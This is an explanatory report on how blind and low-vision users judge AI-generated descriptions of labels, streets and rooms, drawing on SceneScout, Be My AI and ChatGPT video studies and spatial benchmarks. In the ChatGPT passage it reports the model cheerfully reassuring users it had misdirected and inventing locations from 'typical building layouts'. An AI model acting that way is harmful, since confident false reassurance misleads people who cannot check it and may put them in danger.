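# Trust in AI descriptions that users cannot check: how blind and low-vision people decide when to rely on them

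## What is different about a description the user cannot check?

Many blind and low-vision (BLV) people use artificial intelligence to find out what is in a photograph, on a package, on a screen or across a street. They point a phone at the thing, and a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, generates a description that the phone reads aloud. The descriptions are often right and sometimes wrong, and a person with little or no sight may have no way to tell which. Researchers in accessibility and human-computer interaction study how BLV people decide what to act on and how a tool could help them decide well.

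Be My Eyes, a visual-assistance service, lists reading product labels among the most popular uses of its app. Suppose a blind man holds a jar up to his phone, and the app tells him it is tomato and basil sauce, good until March, with no nuts. A sighted person could check that answer by looking at the jar. They would catch a mistake immediately, and after thirty or forty checks they would have a fair idea of how often the app misreads and on what kinds of label. The blind man can do neither. If the sauce tastes of tomato, he knows the app was right about the flavour, but he still knows nothing about the date, and he may discover a mistake about the nuts only if someone has an allergic reaction. Touch, smell or a second app can settle some of these questions, but seldom what the small print says.

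sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* describes a case in which a woman picks the box that the AI points to, then double-checks later and realises that the instruction was wrong. If she hadn't checked, she would have remembered the episode as a success.

Without the app, the man with the jar might have asked a relative. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 BLV people in the United States about asking a machine instead of a person. They argue that when a family member misreads a label, the error is usually visible and easy to correct, while an AI system can state the same error as confidently as a correct answer. "Visible" seems too strong, since a blind listener cannot see a relative's misreading either, but the relative may hesitate or mention that the print is smudged, and can look again when asked. The interviewees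 preferred the phone for small things because it spared their families routine requests, kept some personal matters private and made them feel more independent. They kept financial, medical and navigation-critical questions for a human. Dey and colleagues chose the 19 from 33 respondents for their experience and frequency of use, so we can learn little from the interviews about people who tried these tools and gave up.

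### The tools

Some services connect users with a person by phone. Since 2015, Be My Eyes has connected users with sighted volunteers, who look through the user's camera and talk them through the task. The company reports an average wait of under ten seconds. Aira, a visual interpreting service, offers professional human interpreters.

Early automatic descriptions were much more modest. Alex Katsarakes of the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) gives a typical caption in AFB's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025): "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass." Microsoft released Seeing AI, a free phone app, in 2017. Microsoft's *Seeing AI App is Now Available in the iOS app store* promised descriptions of nearby people, text and objects. *NaviNote* (2026), a paper on a navigation tool for BLV people, reviews earlier work and reports that camera tools for recognising objects and text typically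 named single objects or read out print without the wider context a person needs to get their bearings. Users also often found the camera hard to aim.

Users can now ask today's tools questions about what they describe. Be My Eyes launched Be My AI in September 2023, and *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) named OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model behind it. The user takes a still photo, hears a description, and can then ask questions, send another picture or call a sighted volunteer. Microsoft has since added longer photo descriptions to Seeing AI, along with a way to ask questions about a scanned document (Microsoft, *Seeing AI app launches on Android*).

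Other tools work from a live camera. Google DeepMind developed a prototype with Aira, and its *Project Astra* offered early testers access under live, professional human oversight. Aira's own AI interpreter lets a caller ask for a human at any time, according to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*. When Braille Monitor (2025) reported on the pilot, Aira was not allowing it to be used for outdoor navigation, partly for safety.

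The newest tool is Guided Vision, a feature of Google's voice assistant Gemini Live. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reported its launch on 1 October 2026 for phones running Android 9 or later. The feature describes the surroundings in real time and tells the user aloud how to position the camera, for example by panning right or stepping back. Google developed it with Aira and more than 1,000 of Aira's volunteer testers.

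Envision makes an app and smart glasses for blind users. Its founders announced in *All we had, as far as we could* (2026) that development will stop on 31 December 2026 unless they find a partner, and that the app's online features will then wind down.

The move from captions to conversation gave users more claims to check. A caption such as "dog, person, grass" makes three claims. A paragraph about the same photo may make fifteen, including the dog's breed, the person's age, who is holding the lead and which way they are walking. One of these claims can be wrong while the rest are right, and all of them are worded equally fluently.

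Be My Eyes tells people in *Using Be My AI* not to use the tool for scanning medicines, reading dosages or other safety matters. In a footnote to *September Android Drop*, Google's preview of Guided Vision, Kay (2026) says that the feature can make mistakes and that nobody should use it for navigation or obstacle detection. These warnings rule out whole kinds of task, but they don't help users with the remaining tasks, where some answers will still be wrong. Safety matters are also hard to separate from other tasks in practice. For example, Kay recommends Guided Vision for reading the fine print on food labels, where manufacturers tend to list allergens.

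### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, defined four terms in a 1997 paper. *Use* is when an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, which they said often happens because people who hear too many false alarms stop listening. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for what happens to the people doing it. Katsarakes describes something close to abuse in websites and platforms that replace human-written image descriptions with automatic ones and then treat accessibility as finished.

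Lee and See (2004) built on these terms in *Trust in automation*. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time or confidence in one's own skill can prevent that last step. People can also rely on products despite having doubts about the companies that make them. One of Dey and colleagues' interviewees trusted some technology companies less than Be My Eyes or Microsoft, but used those companies' products anyway because they were so useful and accessible. A questionnaire about trust would have recorded this person's doubts but not that they used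 the products.

For AI descriptions the terms can be stated quite narrowly:

- **Reliance** is acting on a description.
- **Overreliance** is acting on one that is wrong.
- **Underreliance** is setting aside one that is right.
- **Appropriate reliance** is acting on the right ones and leaving the wrong ones alone.

These definitions are stricter than the older ones in one respect. They apply to each description separately, whereas Lee and See compare a person's trust with what the system can do in general. A user can therefore have a sensible opinion of an app and still overrely on one of its descriptions.

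Dey and colleagues point out that most research on trust in automation assumes a user who can inspect an output and compare it with something. Lee and See's opening examples come from settings where somebody could, in principle, look at an instrument or out of a window. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the plane into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

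Lee and See name three bases for trust: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it). Performance is the obvious basis for trusting a describing app, but it is also the one that blindness damages most, because users can judge an app's track record only from answers they have found to be right or wrong. Users who rarely find out must rely on process and purpose. Some of Dey and colleagues' interviewees judged tools by purpose and avoided those from companies they distrusted. But a company's good intentions are little evidence that its model can read an expiry date on a curved lid.

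### Eighty right answers in a hundred

Suppose an app gives 100 answers about labels, and 80 are right. A user who expects each answer to have an 80% chance of being right has good *calibration*, meaning that her confidence in the system matches how often it is right. But because she is equally confident in every answer, she cannot pick out the 20 wrong ones. A user who can pick them out has good *discrimination*, the ability to tell which claims are right and which are wrong.

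A more realistic user falls between them. Suppose 70 of the labels have large print on a flat surface and 30 have small print on a curved one, and the app reads 68 of the first group correctly and 12 of the second. A user who knows this can act on the app's readings of the first group and seek help with the second. The mistakes are as follows.

| What the user does | Wrong answers acted on | Right answers set aside |
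|---|---:|---:|
| Acts on all 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Acts on none | 0 | 80 |
| Acts only on the 70 easy labels | 2 | 12 |
| Picks out every error | 0 | 0 |

The well-calibrated first user can choose only between the top two rows, unless she picks answers at random. She can use the overall rate to decide whether the app is worth using at all, but not to decide which jar to put back.

Discrimination without calibration is a problem too. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and someone gives each right answer a 50% chance of being right and each wrong one 10%. He ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but he expects only 42 to be right. If he acts only on answers he thinks are at least 60% likely to be right, he acts on none of the 80 right ones.

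Lee and See use *calibration* in much the same sense. Their closest term to discrimination is *resolution*, the degree to which a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. A user with poor resolution trusts the app about equally whether it is doing well or badly. They also use *specificity* to mean that a person can trust a system for one function but not another, such as reading print but not judging distance, and that this trust can change from moment to moment with conditions. Discrimination, as used here, is more demanding than resolution or specificity because it concerns single claims, and two claims in the same sentence may differ in accuracy.

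Sighted people get much of the resolution and specificity of their trust from looking. They notice the glare on the packet or the thumb over the lens, and lower their expectations before the app has answered. A blind user cannot see these signs that a picture will be hard to describe. Some tools partly make up for this. Be My Eyes tells users that Be My AI will ask for another photo when the first is out of focus or badly centred, and that they can ask it whether a picture is blurred. This helps with bad photographs, but much less with sharp ones that the model misreads.

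### Why more trust is the wrong goal

A rise in trust ratings is poor evidence that a design has helped hesitant users. A warmer voice or more confident wording could raise their trust without making any answer more accurate. In the example, a user with complete trust acts on all 100 answers, including the 20 that are wrong. More trust is an improvement only if users trusted the app too little before, and somebody has to check the answers to know that.

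Trusting a system less may not make a user more careful either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The result surprised the field, and it comes from one condition of a laboratory study with automation quite unlike a talking camera.

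Overreliance on the description of the jar's label can lead the man to serve nuts to a guest who is allergic to them. Underreliance makes him less independent, because he hears a correct description, does not believe it, and either waits for his sister to come home and read him the label or cooks something else. Each case like this is minor, but a person who depends on descriptions all day may have many of them. Dey and colleagues' interviewees valued the tools in large part because they freed them from asking other people for this kind of help.

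Users are also more likely to notice when they have believed a false description, as the woman with the wrong box did, than when they have rejected a true one. Someone who ignores a correct description of a sauce usually never learns that the app was right, because people don't go back to check. Complaints and incident reports will therefore tend to miss the harm from believing too little. Hesitation alone doesn't show whether a user is right to doubt a description. When people paused over the street descriptions of SceneScout, a research prototype for exploring a place before travelling there, they may have been setting aside good information or wisely declining bad information, depending on what was in the street.

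## Why did blind users hesitate over AI descriptions of streets?

Sighted people often look at a street online before they go there, using the panoramic photographs on Google Street View and similar services to find out whether a bus stop has a shelter or which side of a café the door is on. Screen readers cannot read these photographs. For *SceneScout*, Jain, Findlater and Gleason (2025) built a prototype that turns them into text, and ten blind and low-vision people tried it. Jain was a Columbia University doctoral student interning at Apple, where the other two worked.

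Most of the ten participants liked SceneScout and expected to use it, but they were reluctant to believe it fully. Jain and colleagues also checked a sample of the descriptions, sentence by sentence, against the photographs, which lets us compare the participants' doubts with the actual errors.

### How SceneScout describes a street

SceneScout is an *agent*, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over several steps. It uses the map coordinates of its current position to fetch the photographs for that spot from Apple Maps, along with the directions it can move next and the names of nearby businesses and bus stops. It then sends the photographs and map data to GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, with written instructions and a sample answer. GPT-4o returns a short description of one or two sentences, a medium one of three or four, and a long one of about eight. The user picks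 a length on a web page that works with screen readers.

In Route Preview mode, the user enters a start and a destination. The agent moves along the route in steps of 30 to 40 metres and lists a description of each step in a table. GPT-4o receives a 360-degree view at junctions and only the 180 degrees ahead elsewhere. The preview ends with a more detailed description of the destination, including the pavement, signs and any landmarks that could help someone find it.

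Virtual Exploration has no fixed route. The user types in a purpose. Jain and colleagues give the example of a house buyer who wants a quiet residential area with parks. The user can also add keywords, such as schools. The agent describes a block, stops at the next junction, describes what lies in each direction and recommends one. The user can follow the recommendation or go another way.

Some of the participants' later complaints were about things that Jain and colleagues had asked for or tried to prevent in their instructions to GPT-4o. The researchers wrote that the photographs were old and that descriptions should favour things likely to last. They asked for the direction and distance of nearby places, and whether each junction had audible pedestrian signals, which use sound to tell people when to cross. They gave no wording for cases where the photographs left it unclear whether a junction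 had these signals.

The paper includes a sample preview of a walk north along Westlake Avenue. The short description of one junction places a shop, California Closets, 59 metres north, while the long description places it 59 metres to the left, which is west for someone heading north. A blind user could catch this contradiction by reading both descriptions, but the page offers them as alternatives, and few users would think to compare them.

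### The user study

All ten participants worked for the same large US technology company, and six were software engineers. Nine were totally blind and one had low vision. They were aged 31 to 60, and all but one rated themselves at least moderately proficient with navigation technology for blind people.

Each participant spent 90 to 120 minutes on a video call and tried both modes. In each mode they began with a place they knew, usually a neighbourhood where they had lived or worked, then moved to an unfamiliar downtown area in a major US city. In the familiar places they could compare the descriptions with what they remembered, which was the closest they came to checking an answer. They thought aloud as they went, and after each mode they answered questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average answers, with standard deviations in brackets to show how widely the answers varied.

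| Question | Route Preview | Virtual Exploration |
|---|---:|---:|
| How relevant are the descriptions? | 3.9 (1.2) | 4.4 (0.7) |
| How useful are they? | 4.1 (0.7) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| How trustworthy are they? | 3.5 (1.2) | 3.5 (0.7) |
| How confident are you about what to expect there? | 3.8 (0.6) | 3.5 (0.5) |
| How likely are you to use this in a familiar place? | 3.9 (1.2) | 4.4 (0.7) |
| How likely are you to use this in an unfamiliar place? | 4.5 (0.7) | 4.5 (0.7) |

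On the trust question, 3 meant "moderately trustworthy" and 4 meant "very trustworthy", so the average rating of 3.5 was halfway between the two. Both modes had this average, but people disagreed more about routes. With ten participants and that average, a standard deviation of 1.2 is possible only if at least one person rated the route descriptions 1 or 2, which meant slightly trustworthy at best.

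Participants rated their trust in each mode only once, after exploring both places, so the ratings can't show whether they trusted descriptions of familiar places more. Their remarks suggest that they did. One participant was reassured when a description of Central Avenue correctly mentioned apartment buildings with shops on the ground floor. This person rated the descriptions 4 rather than 5 because "my sample size isn't big enough". This caution was sensible because a few correct descriptions of a familiar street are only weak evidence that descriptions of a street in another city will be correct.

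The participants also rated their willingness to use SceneScout in unfamiliar places (4.5) higher than its trustworthiness (3.5). These answers are compatible if people use a description to form an expectation and then check it when they arrive. The participant with low vision said, "I don't trust nothing until I touch that pedestrian signal," but added that the description still gave him an idea of what ought to be there. He hesitated to believe a description until he could check it by touch, which is easier with a signal pole than with most of what SceneScout describes.

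### What made people hesitate

Several complaints were about location. SceneScout's descriptions noted when a junction had curb cuts, the ramps where a pavement slopes down to the road, but not how they were laid out. A participant who uses a white cane found this true but too vague for planning a crossing. He said that some corners in his city have two curb cuts at 90 degrees to each other, while others have a single one at 45 degrees, and he wanted to know which corner had which. The difference matters because a person who walks straight down a diagonal ramp can end up heading for the middle of the junction.

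Another participant objected that the descriptions kept the viewpoint of the vehicle that took the photographs, so users had to work out where things would be for someone on the pavement. For example, if a shop is on the right of the car, a person on the right-hand pavement may pass its door, but a person on the left-hand pavement would have to cross the road to reach it. The participant wanted SceneScout to describe locations from the pedestrian's position instead. Viewpoint is one of several reasons why models get locations wrong, and a better model could probably correct for it in many cases.

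Some descriptions were false. In one, GPT-4o misread a sign and identified a street as Figueroa Avenue. The participant who received this description knew the area, went through the neighbouring streets from memory and realised that there was no Figueroa Avenue there. The instructions for the later error check appear to include the same case, a "Freeway" sign read as "Figueroa Avenue". Someone new to the neighbourhood would have had no reason to doubt the description, because Figueroa Avenue is a plausible street name.

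SceneScout also described audible pedestrian signals that did not exist to one participant, who said, "If the data is incorrect, I'm not going to trust it at all." His reaction is understandable, because a person may choose a route for such a signal and then find none at the crossing. But if he applied this rule strictly, he would also disregard the tool's many correct statements. He could do better by doubting its claims about signals in particular if they are wrong unusually often, but he would need more than one example to know whether they are.

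During Virtual Exploration, the participant with low vision heard that a neighbourhood was quiet and asked, "How does it know that it's a quiet residential area?" He suspected that the model was making it up, and he wanted the facts so that he could draw the conclusion himself. A photograph contains no sound, so the model has to infer quietness from other things. In the paper's house-buying example, the buyer asks for a quiet residential area, and SceneScout then recommends a street because its homes, parked cars, trees and well-kept pavements indicate "a quieter residential area". Users should give less weight to a description that repeats their own wish as a finding. A sighted buyer would at least notice that the picture shows only some trees and parked cars. Another participant was annoyed by "landscaped area", which could mean grass, dirt or a park.

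Participants also disliked unrequested advice. One description called the pavements wide but advised caution because of parked vehicles and other obstructions. "Don't tell me what I should do," a participant responded. "Tell me the information." Another pointed out that the system could not know how a user would cross a street. Some might use a second app to learn when the walk sign is on, and others might video-call a friend. Participants did not want descriptions to say that textured paving was "for blind people" either.

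The assumptions about users came partly from the instructions given to the model. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe landmarks around a destination that could help a person with a white cane, and the sample preview describes the pavement as "wide enough to easily navigate with a white cane". Five of the ten participants did not use a cane; four of them had guide dogs and one used no mobility aid. Most of these complaints are more about tone than accuracy, and a person can resent advice while believing every fact in it. The complaints may still affect trust, because a wrong assumption about the listener is one of the few mistakes a blind user can recognise immediately.

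The last complaint was that descriptions could be out of date. One description warned of a construction zone, and a participant remarked that the work might have finished since, or might have been going on the year before. Jain and colleagues had anticipated this, and their instructions used construction as an example of something that may already be over, but GPT-4o mentioned it anyway. Participants also heard about passing vehicles, such as FedEx trucks. Jain and colleagues cite two analyses of Google Street View, covering about 1,000 and 74,000 panoramas, which both found an average age of two years, so even an accurate description of a photograph can mislead someone about the street today.

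Participants still wanted the descriptions. One was glad to hear about the skywalks that link buildings in downtown Minneapolis, because she had needed to ask people about them when she moved there. She also learned of a sign barring ordinary vehicles from Nicollet Avenue, which explained why nobody could catch an Uber there. Another participant, who had only crossed one area by bus, thought he could walk there after hearing that its pavements were decent. A user who ignored every SceneScout description would miss information like this, most of which is hard to get without asking a sighted person.

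### How often the descriptions were wrong

Jain and colleagues took the 40 logs from the user study, two for each participant in each mode, and randomly sampled 20% of the descriptions, which gave them 126 descriptions with over 550 sentences. Two researchers rated a small subset together and resolved their disagreements, then one of them rated the rest. They rated 72% of sentences correct, 14% partly correct and 8% incorrect. They could not tell whether the remaining 6% were correct. The rating instructions give the example of a street sign that is partly hidden in the photograph. In these cases, GPT-4o had made a statement that a sighted person could not check from the picture.

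Sentences rated "partly correct" can include mistakes that could matter a great deal to a pedestrian. The rating instructions give the example of a description that puts a bus stop on the right when it is on the left. A sighted person would see the stop and cross the road, but a blind person might spend several minutes searching the wrong pavement. For this use, it seems fairer to count partly correct sentences as faulty, which brings the total to 22 in every 100.

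| Type of error | Example | Share of errors | Sentences in every 100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Plausible detail that is not there | Pedestrian signals at a crossing without any | 40% | about 9 |
| Wrong text, number, colour or other fact | "Freeway" read as "Figueroa Avenue" | 19% | about 4 |
| Wrong position | "Left" instead of "right" | 16% | 3 or 4 |
| Wholly invented object | A "Maintenance Yard" sign | 16% | 3 or 4 |

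The last column is a rough calculation that assumes one error in each faulty sentence. The four types add up to 91%, and the rest are presumably inaccurate adjectives and other errors, which were also options on the rating form. Jain and colleagues use *hallucination* only for wholly invented objects, which nothing in the photograph or the map data suggests. If the word covers any content that the image does not support, the plausible details are hallucinations too, and the two types together make up more than half of the errors.

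Plausible errors are hard to notice because they match what the listener expects. Many downtown junctions have pedestrian signals, so experience of other junctions makes a false report of one more believable. The participant who caught the false street name, Figueroa Avenue, did so because it conflicted with a layout he remembered. On an unfamiliar route, a listener may have nothing that contradicts the description until they reach the crossing.

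Hearing the claim again does not help much either. In SceneScout's output, 31% of sentences repeated something from the previous description. The system sends each description back to GPT-4o with the next set of photographs to keep the account coherent, so two descriptions that agree are not independent.

Jain and colleagues conclude that users would be unlikely to catch many of these errors unless they knew the area. This seems right given the types of error, but it is an inference. They did not report how many errors participants noticed in each session, so we cannot tell whether people hesitated over the sentences that were wrong.

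Errors also accumulate over a description. If each sentence had an independent 22% chance of being faulty, only about one in seven of the eight-sentence descriptions would have no faults, and about half would contain at least one sentence that was entirely wrong. The real figures are probably somewhat better, because errors tend to cluster in difficult scenes. Shorter descriptions would not clearly solve this. In Route Preview, short descriptions had more faulty sentences, often because each sentence contained more claims. Participants preferred short and medium descriptions for routes.

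Much of what bothered the participants would not lower the 72% score, so a model could score close to 100% and still give users good reasons to hesitate. A sentence that mentions curb cuts without their layout is correct. A sentence about a construction zone in the photograph also counts as correct, even if the work ended a year ago, because the researchers compared each sentence with the images and map data, not with the street. They recorded adjectives such as "quiet" and "well-maintained" separately, as subjective language, and found that 25% of sentences mixed subjective and objective information.

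The abstract's claim that 95% of what SceneScout describes is stable also needs careful reading. The figure combines the 79% of sentences that the researchers thought likely to stay true with another 16% that might, including statements about how busy a street is and about seasonal features. The researchers did not go back to the streets to check.

Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues (2025), in *StreetReaderAI*, noticed that blind users tended to trust an AI about streets, even when it was wrong. They tested a similar tool from Google with eleven blind users, who mostly preferred asking the AI about the scene to listening to ready-made descriptions. Of 816 questions, the AI answered 86.3% correctly and 3.9% incorrectly. It declined to answer 6.6%, and most of the rest were partly correct. These percentages don't show which tool is more accurate, because they count answers to questions rather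 than sentences in descriptions. The difference in attitudes may be partly due to how the studies were done. Jain and colleagues asked people to rate and discuss how trustworthy the descriptions were, which may bring out doubts that people don't act on, so the same person could say that AI hallucinates and then accept a false report of a pedestrian signal.

### What the researchers suggest

Jain and colleagues propose several ways to help users decide what to believe, though they tested none of them in this study. Users could check a description on demand by exploring the image through touch or asking follow-up questions. Software could also look for inconsistencies before the user hears the description, and descriptions could mention specific reasons for doubt, such as a tree in front of a sign.

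The simplest proposal seems to be giving the date of the photograph. The participant who was told about a construction zone would then have known whether the report was three months or three years old, though a date wouldn't help when the AI invents a signal.

They also suggest comparing the descriptions with map data, which they found generally more accurate and up to date, though less detailed. This might have caught the Figueroa Avenue error, because SceneScout takes its position from map coordinates and labels route steps with street addresses, so it had a source for the correct street name besides the sign. Map data would help less with curb cuts or pavement conditions, because maps mostly cover businesses and driving directions. Jain and colleagues want future systems to distinguish reliable map data from the more variable descriptions, and users who knew which claims came from the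 map could trust those more.

Participants asked for some features that would make descriptions more useful but no easier to check. They wanted descriptions that adapt to a person's preferences over several sessions, a way to retrace their steps in Virtual Exploration, and very short descriptions while walking. Errors in descriptions given while walking would be much more dangerous, because the person would be in current traffic while hearing a description of an old photograph.

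### How far the results reach

A study of ten people can reveal reasons for hesitation, but not how common each reason is. Six of the ten write software for a living, and Jain and colleagues expect that the group knew more about AI than most blind and low-vision people do. People with less experience might be more trusting, because they have heard less about hallucination, or more suspicious of the whole idea. We can't tell which from this study. Only one participant had low vision, so there is also little evidence about people who could check part of a description with the sight they have.

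Participants heard descriptions on a call and said what they would do, but they did not walk anywhere. Even the one who insisted on touching the pedestrian signal had no chance to do so. The study therefore measured trust and intentions but not reliance. It cannot show how many would have chosen a route because of a false signal, or avoided a good one because they doubted a true description.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models, so the 72% accuracy figure may not apply to street descriptions today. Newer models may well misread fewer signs and invent fewer objects. Other reasons for hesitation have little to do with the model, since the photographs will still be out of date and contain no sound.

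Jain, Findlater and Gleason (2026) later published a version of the paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. It does not appear to be a new test, since an online summary gives the same sample size and make-up, the same model (GPT-4o) and the same figures of 72% correct and 8% incorrect. However, the summary describes the errors as evenly split among four types, whereas plausible details accounted for 40% of them in the 2025 version.

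SceneScout is also one of four projects in Jain's doctoral dissertation, *Enabling Agency in Access to Visual Experiences for Blind Users* (2026). Jain argues that to act on their own terms, people must know what options exist, be able to choose among them, and get clear feedback on what their choice led to. He credits SceneScout with supporting the first two and links feedback to a different project, StreetNav, which uses public street cameras to guide people as they walk.

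## Why is location so hard to trust?

SceneScout's users objected to descriptions that mentioned curb cuts without their layout and to directions given from the car's viewpoint. Both complaints were about location, and a claim about location can go wrong in more ways than a claim that something exists. Whether a street has a bus stop is the same for everyone on it, but "the bus stop is ten metres ahead on the right" is true only for someone standing in a particular place and facing a particular way. A blind listener has to work out both from the words.

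### The parts of a location

*Spatial precision* means how exactly a description gives a thing's position, and from which viewpoint. The first part of it is the point of origin, the place the description measures from, which may be the camera, the user's body, the user's hand or a door they have just come through. The camera and the body are in nearly the same place when someone holds a phone at their chest, but not when the photograph was taken from a car two years ago.

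The meaning of a description's direction words also depends on its frame of reference. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three. An egocentric frame starts from the observer, as in "on your left". A world-centric frame uses coordinates outside the observer, such as compass points. An object-centric frame uses the object's own sides, as in "behind the car", where forward is the direction the bonnet faces. Two people using different frames can therefore describe the same scene differently and both be correct.

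Many blind people learn to describe directions relative to their own body as hours on a clock face, with twelve o'clock straight ahead and three o'clock directly to the right. *InSight* (2026), a navigation assistant, gives every direction in clock terms because users know them from mobility training and because "two o'clock" is more exact than "right". Most respondents in its preliminary study also preferred clock directions. But each hour covers 30 degrees, so a correct "two o'clock" can be 15 degrees off. At ten metres, that is about 2.6 metres to one side, enough to miss a door.

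Distance needs a unit that the listener can use. *VLAN* (2026), a paper on accessible navigation, lists distances in steps, clock directions and explicit warnings of risk among the requirements for guiding blind people. It found this kind of guidance much harder for models than ordinary route description. Steps are easy to count while walking, but their length varies from person to person, so twenty steps can take one walker 12 metres and another 15.

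A description can sometimes give an object's position relative to another object instead of its distance. A man who knows where his laptop is can find a cup "just left of the laptop" by hand, without being told how far away either is. But "left" may be wrong for him if he isn't on the same side of the table as the camera.

### True of the picture, wrong for the pedestrian

Suppose a camera car drives north and photographs a bus stop at the east kerb. A model describes the stop as "to the right", which is correct from the car's position. But a woman walking north on the east pavement has the road on her left, so the kerb and the bus stop are on her left too. If she follows the description, she turns away from the stop and towards the shop fronts.

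| Where the listener is | Where the stop is |
|---|---|
| In the camera car, heading north | Right |
| East pavement, walking north | Left |
| East pavement, walking south | Right |
| West pavement, walking north | Right, across the road |
| West pavement, walking south | Left, across the road |

"To the right" is correct for only two of the four pedestrians, which is no better than chance. All four would get a correct location from "at the east kerb", but they have to know which way they are facing to use it.

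A direction can match the photograph but mislead a pedestrian who is standing somewhere else or heading another way. A sighted person checking it against the photograph would still mark it correct, so the 72% of SceneScout's sentences rated correct may include some of these directions. Making the model more accurate wouldn't fix this by itself, because the model would also need the listener's position and heading.

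### What happened when people used the tools

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people, four of them totally blind, who used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of Be My AI. Each did five tasks in a lab, used the app in daily life for a ten-day diary study and then discussed the results in an interview. The researchers collected 418 interactions. About 10% of the diary interactions included questions about where something was, although Be My Eyes states in its terms that the tool is not a mobility aid.

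Participants generally trusted the app less for finding things than for describing scenes, identifying objects or reading text. One did not trust it for "moving from one area to another". Another preferred a person's help when traffic cones blocked her path. This ranking comes from interviews, with no matching error rates for each kind of task, so we can't tell whether locations deserved less trust. Some of the reluctance had little to do with accuracy. One woman would not use the app in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings, which even a perfect description could do.

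Many of the complaints were about the reference point for locations. By default, Be My AI gave positions within the picture, such as "top left of the image". This is of little use to someone who can't see the picture and may not know exactly where the phone was pointing. Some participants wanted positions relative to themselves or to a hand in the shot, and others wanted them relative to a familiar object. One asked for directions such as "to the left of your hand" and for distances in steps.

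Participants found ways to get such answers. One told the app that she was blind and could not see what was in the frame, and it then gave more detail about what was near the object she wanted. Another asked which shelf from the top held a box of food, and then how far along it was from left to right. She needed ten rounds of questions to find the ranch dressing in her fridge. So the model could often give a more useful location from the same kind of picture, but users had to know what to ask for.

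Good feedback from users does not show that the directions worked. In the lab, one participant rated a description of the room as helpful even though she could not find the door from the app's answers alone.

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether live video, in which the camera moves with the user, solves the problem. Six blind people and two people with low vision used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI released in December 2024. In two-hour sessions with two researchers beside them, they worked through nine scenarios. Four involved objects such as spice bottles, and five involved places, such as finding an umbrella in a room or the lift on an unfamiliar floor.

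ChatGPT handled still objects fairly well, correctly picking the chocolate bar with the most cocoa from three bars with visible labels. Its directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear, a problem all eight participants raised. It directed one woman to a staircase behind her while she was pointing the camera forwards, and the researchers' video showed no staircase there. It also placed a lift behind a wooden door and, when the participant questioned this, replied that it had assumed so from "typical building layouts".

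Other mistakes happened because the tool lost track of the user's movements. One participant had already turned to face the right way when ChatGPT told her to turn round and go back. Another, searching for the umbrella, got directions to a part of the room she had just searched. Each answer might have been reasonable for a person who had just arrived. Directions relative to the user's body are only valid until the user turns, so a tool that gives them has to keep updating them.

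ChatGPT also encouraged people it had already misdirected, with phrases such as "You're almost there! Just a few steps forward." One participant worried that a person could hear this just before stepping off an edge.

A direction can be usable without a distance or clock position. A woman with some sight in one eye was looking for a building's entrance but could not make out the glass doors that ChatGPT had described. She asked for another landmark, and ChatGPT directed her towards a bright area. She reached the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in. The direction remained correct however she turned, and she could check it herself at every step, which a totally blind person could not have done.

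Chang and colleagues described the directions in general terms without counting how many were wrong, and they chose tasks that would be difficult for the system. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so we need newer tests to know how much of what they found still applies.

### What newer models can and cannot do

The 2026 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, show large gains on some parts of location and small gains on others. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), a paper on data for robots and other physical AI, compares several generations of models on the same 500 questions about 20 scenes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, the model SceneScout uses.

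| Type of question | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Height | 88 | 95 | 98 |
| Relative position | 77 | 90 | 93 |
| Depth | 70 | 93 | 92 |
| Rotation | 28 | 57 | 72 |
| Translation (change of place) | 42 | 43 | 50 |
| Distance | 18 | 18 | 27 |

Each type had only about 84 questions, so the gain on distance amounts to eight more correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, had the best score on distance, at 33%. *From Sight to Foresight* (2026) similarly found that GPT-6 Astra and three other commercial models tended to do better on directions than on distance or speed.

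AI models have nearly solved simple left-or-right questions when left and right are judged from the camera's viewpoint. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a picture, described how an object would move, and asked about the result. GPT-6 Astra answered 95% of the left-or-right questions correctly on real photographs and 98% on simulated ones, while people scored 86.7% on both.

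Scores fall when the model has to combine pictures and give a finer direction. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions about two objects that never appeared in the same picture. Each answer was one of eight directions, so guessing would score 12.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% when the direction was relative to the first camera and 50.8% when it was relative to an object's own front. The second task resembles the pedestrian's problem with the bus stop, since the answer depends on which way something other than the camera is facing. That task had only 63 questions, and the best model on it, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 60.3%.

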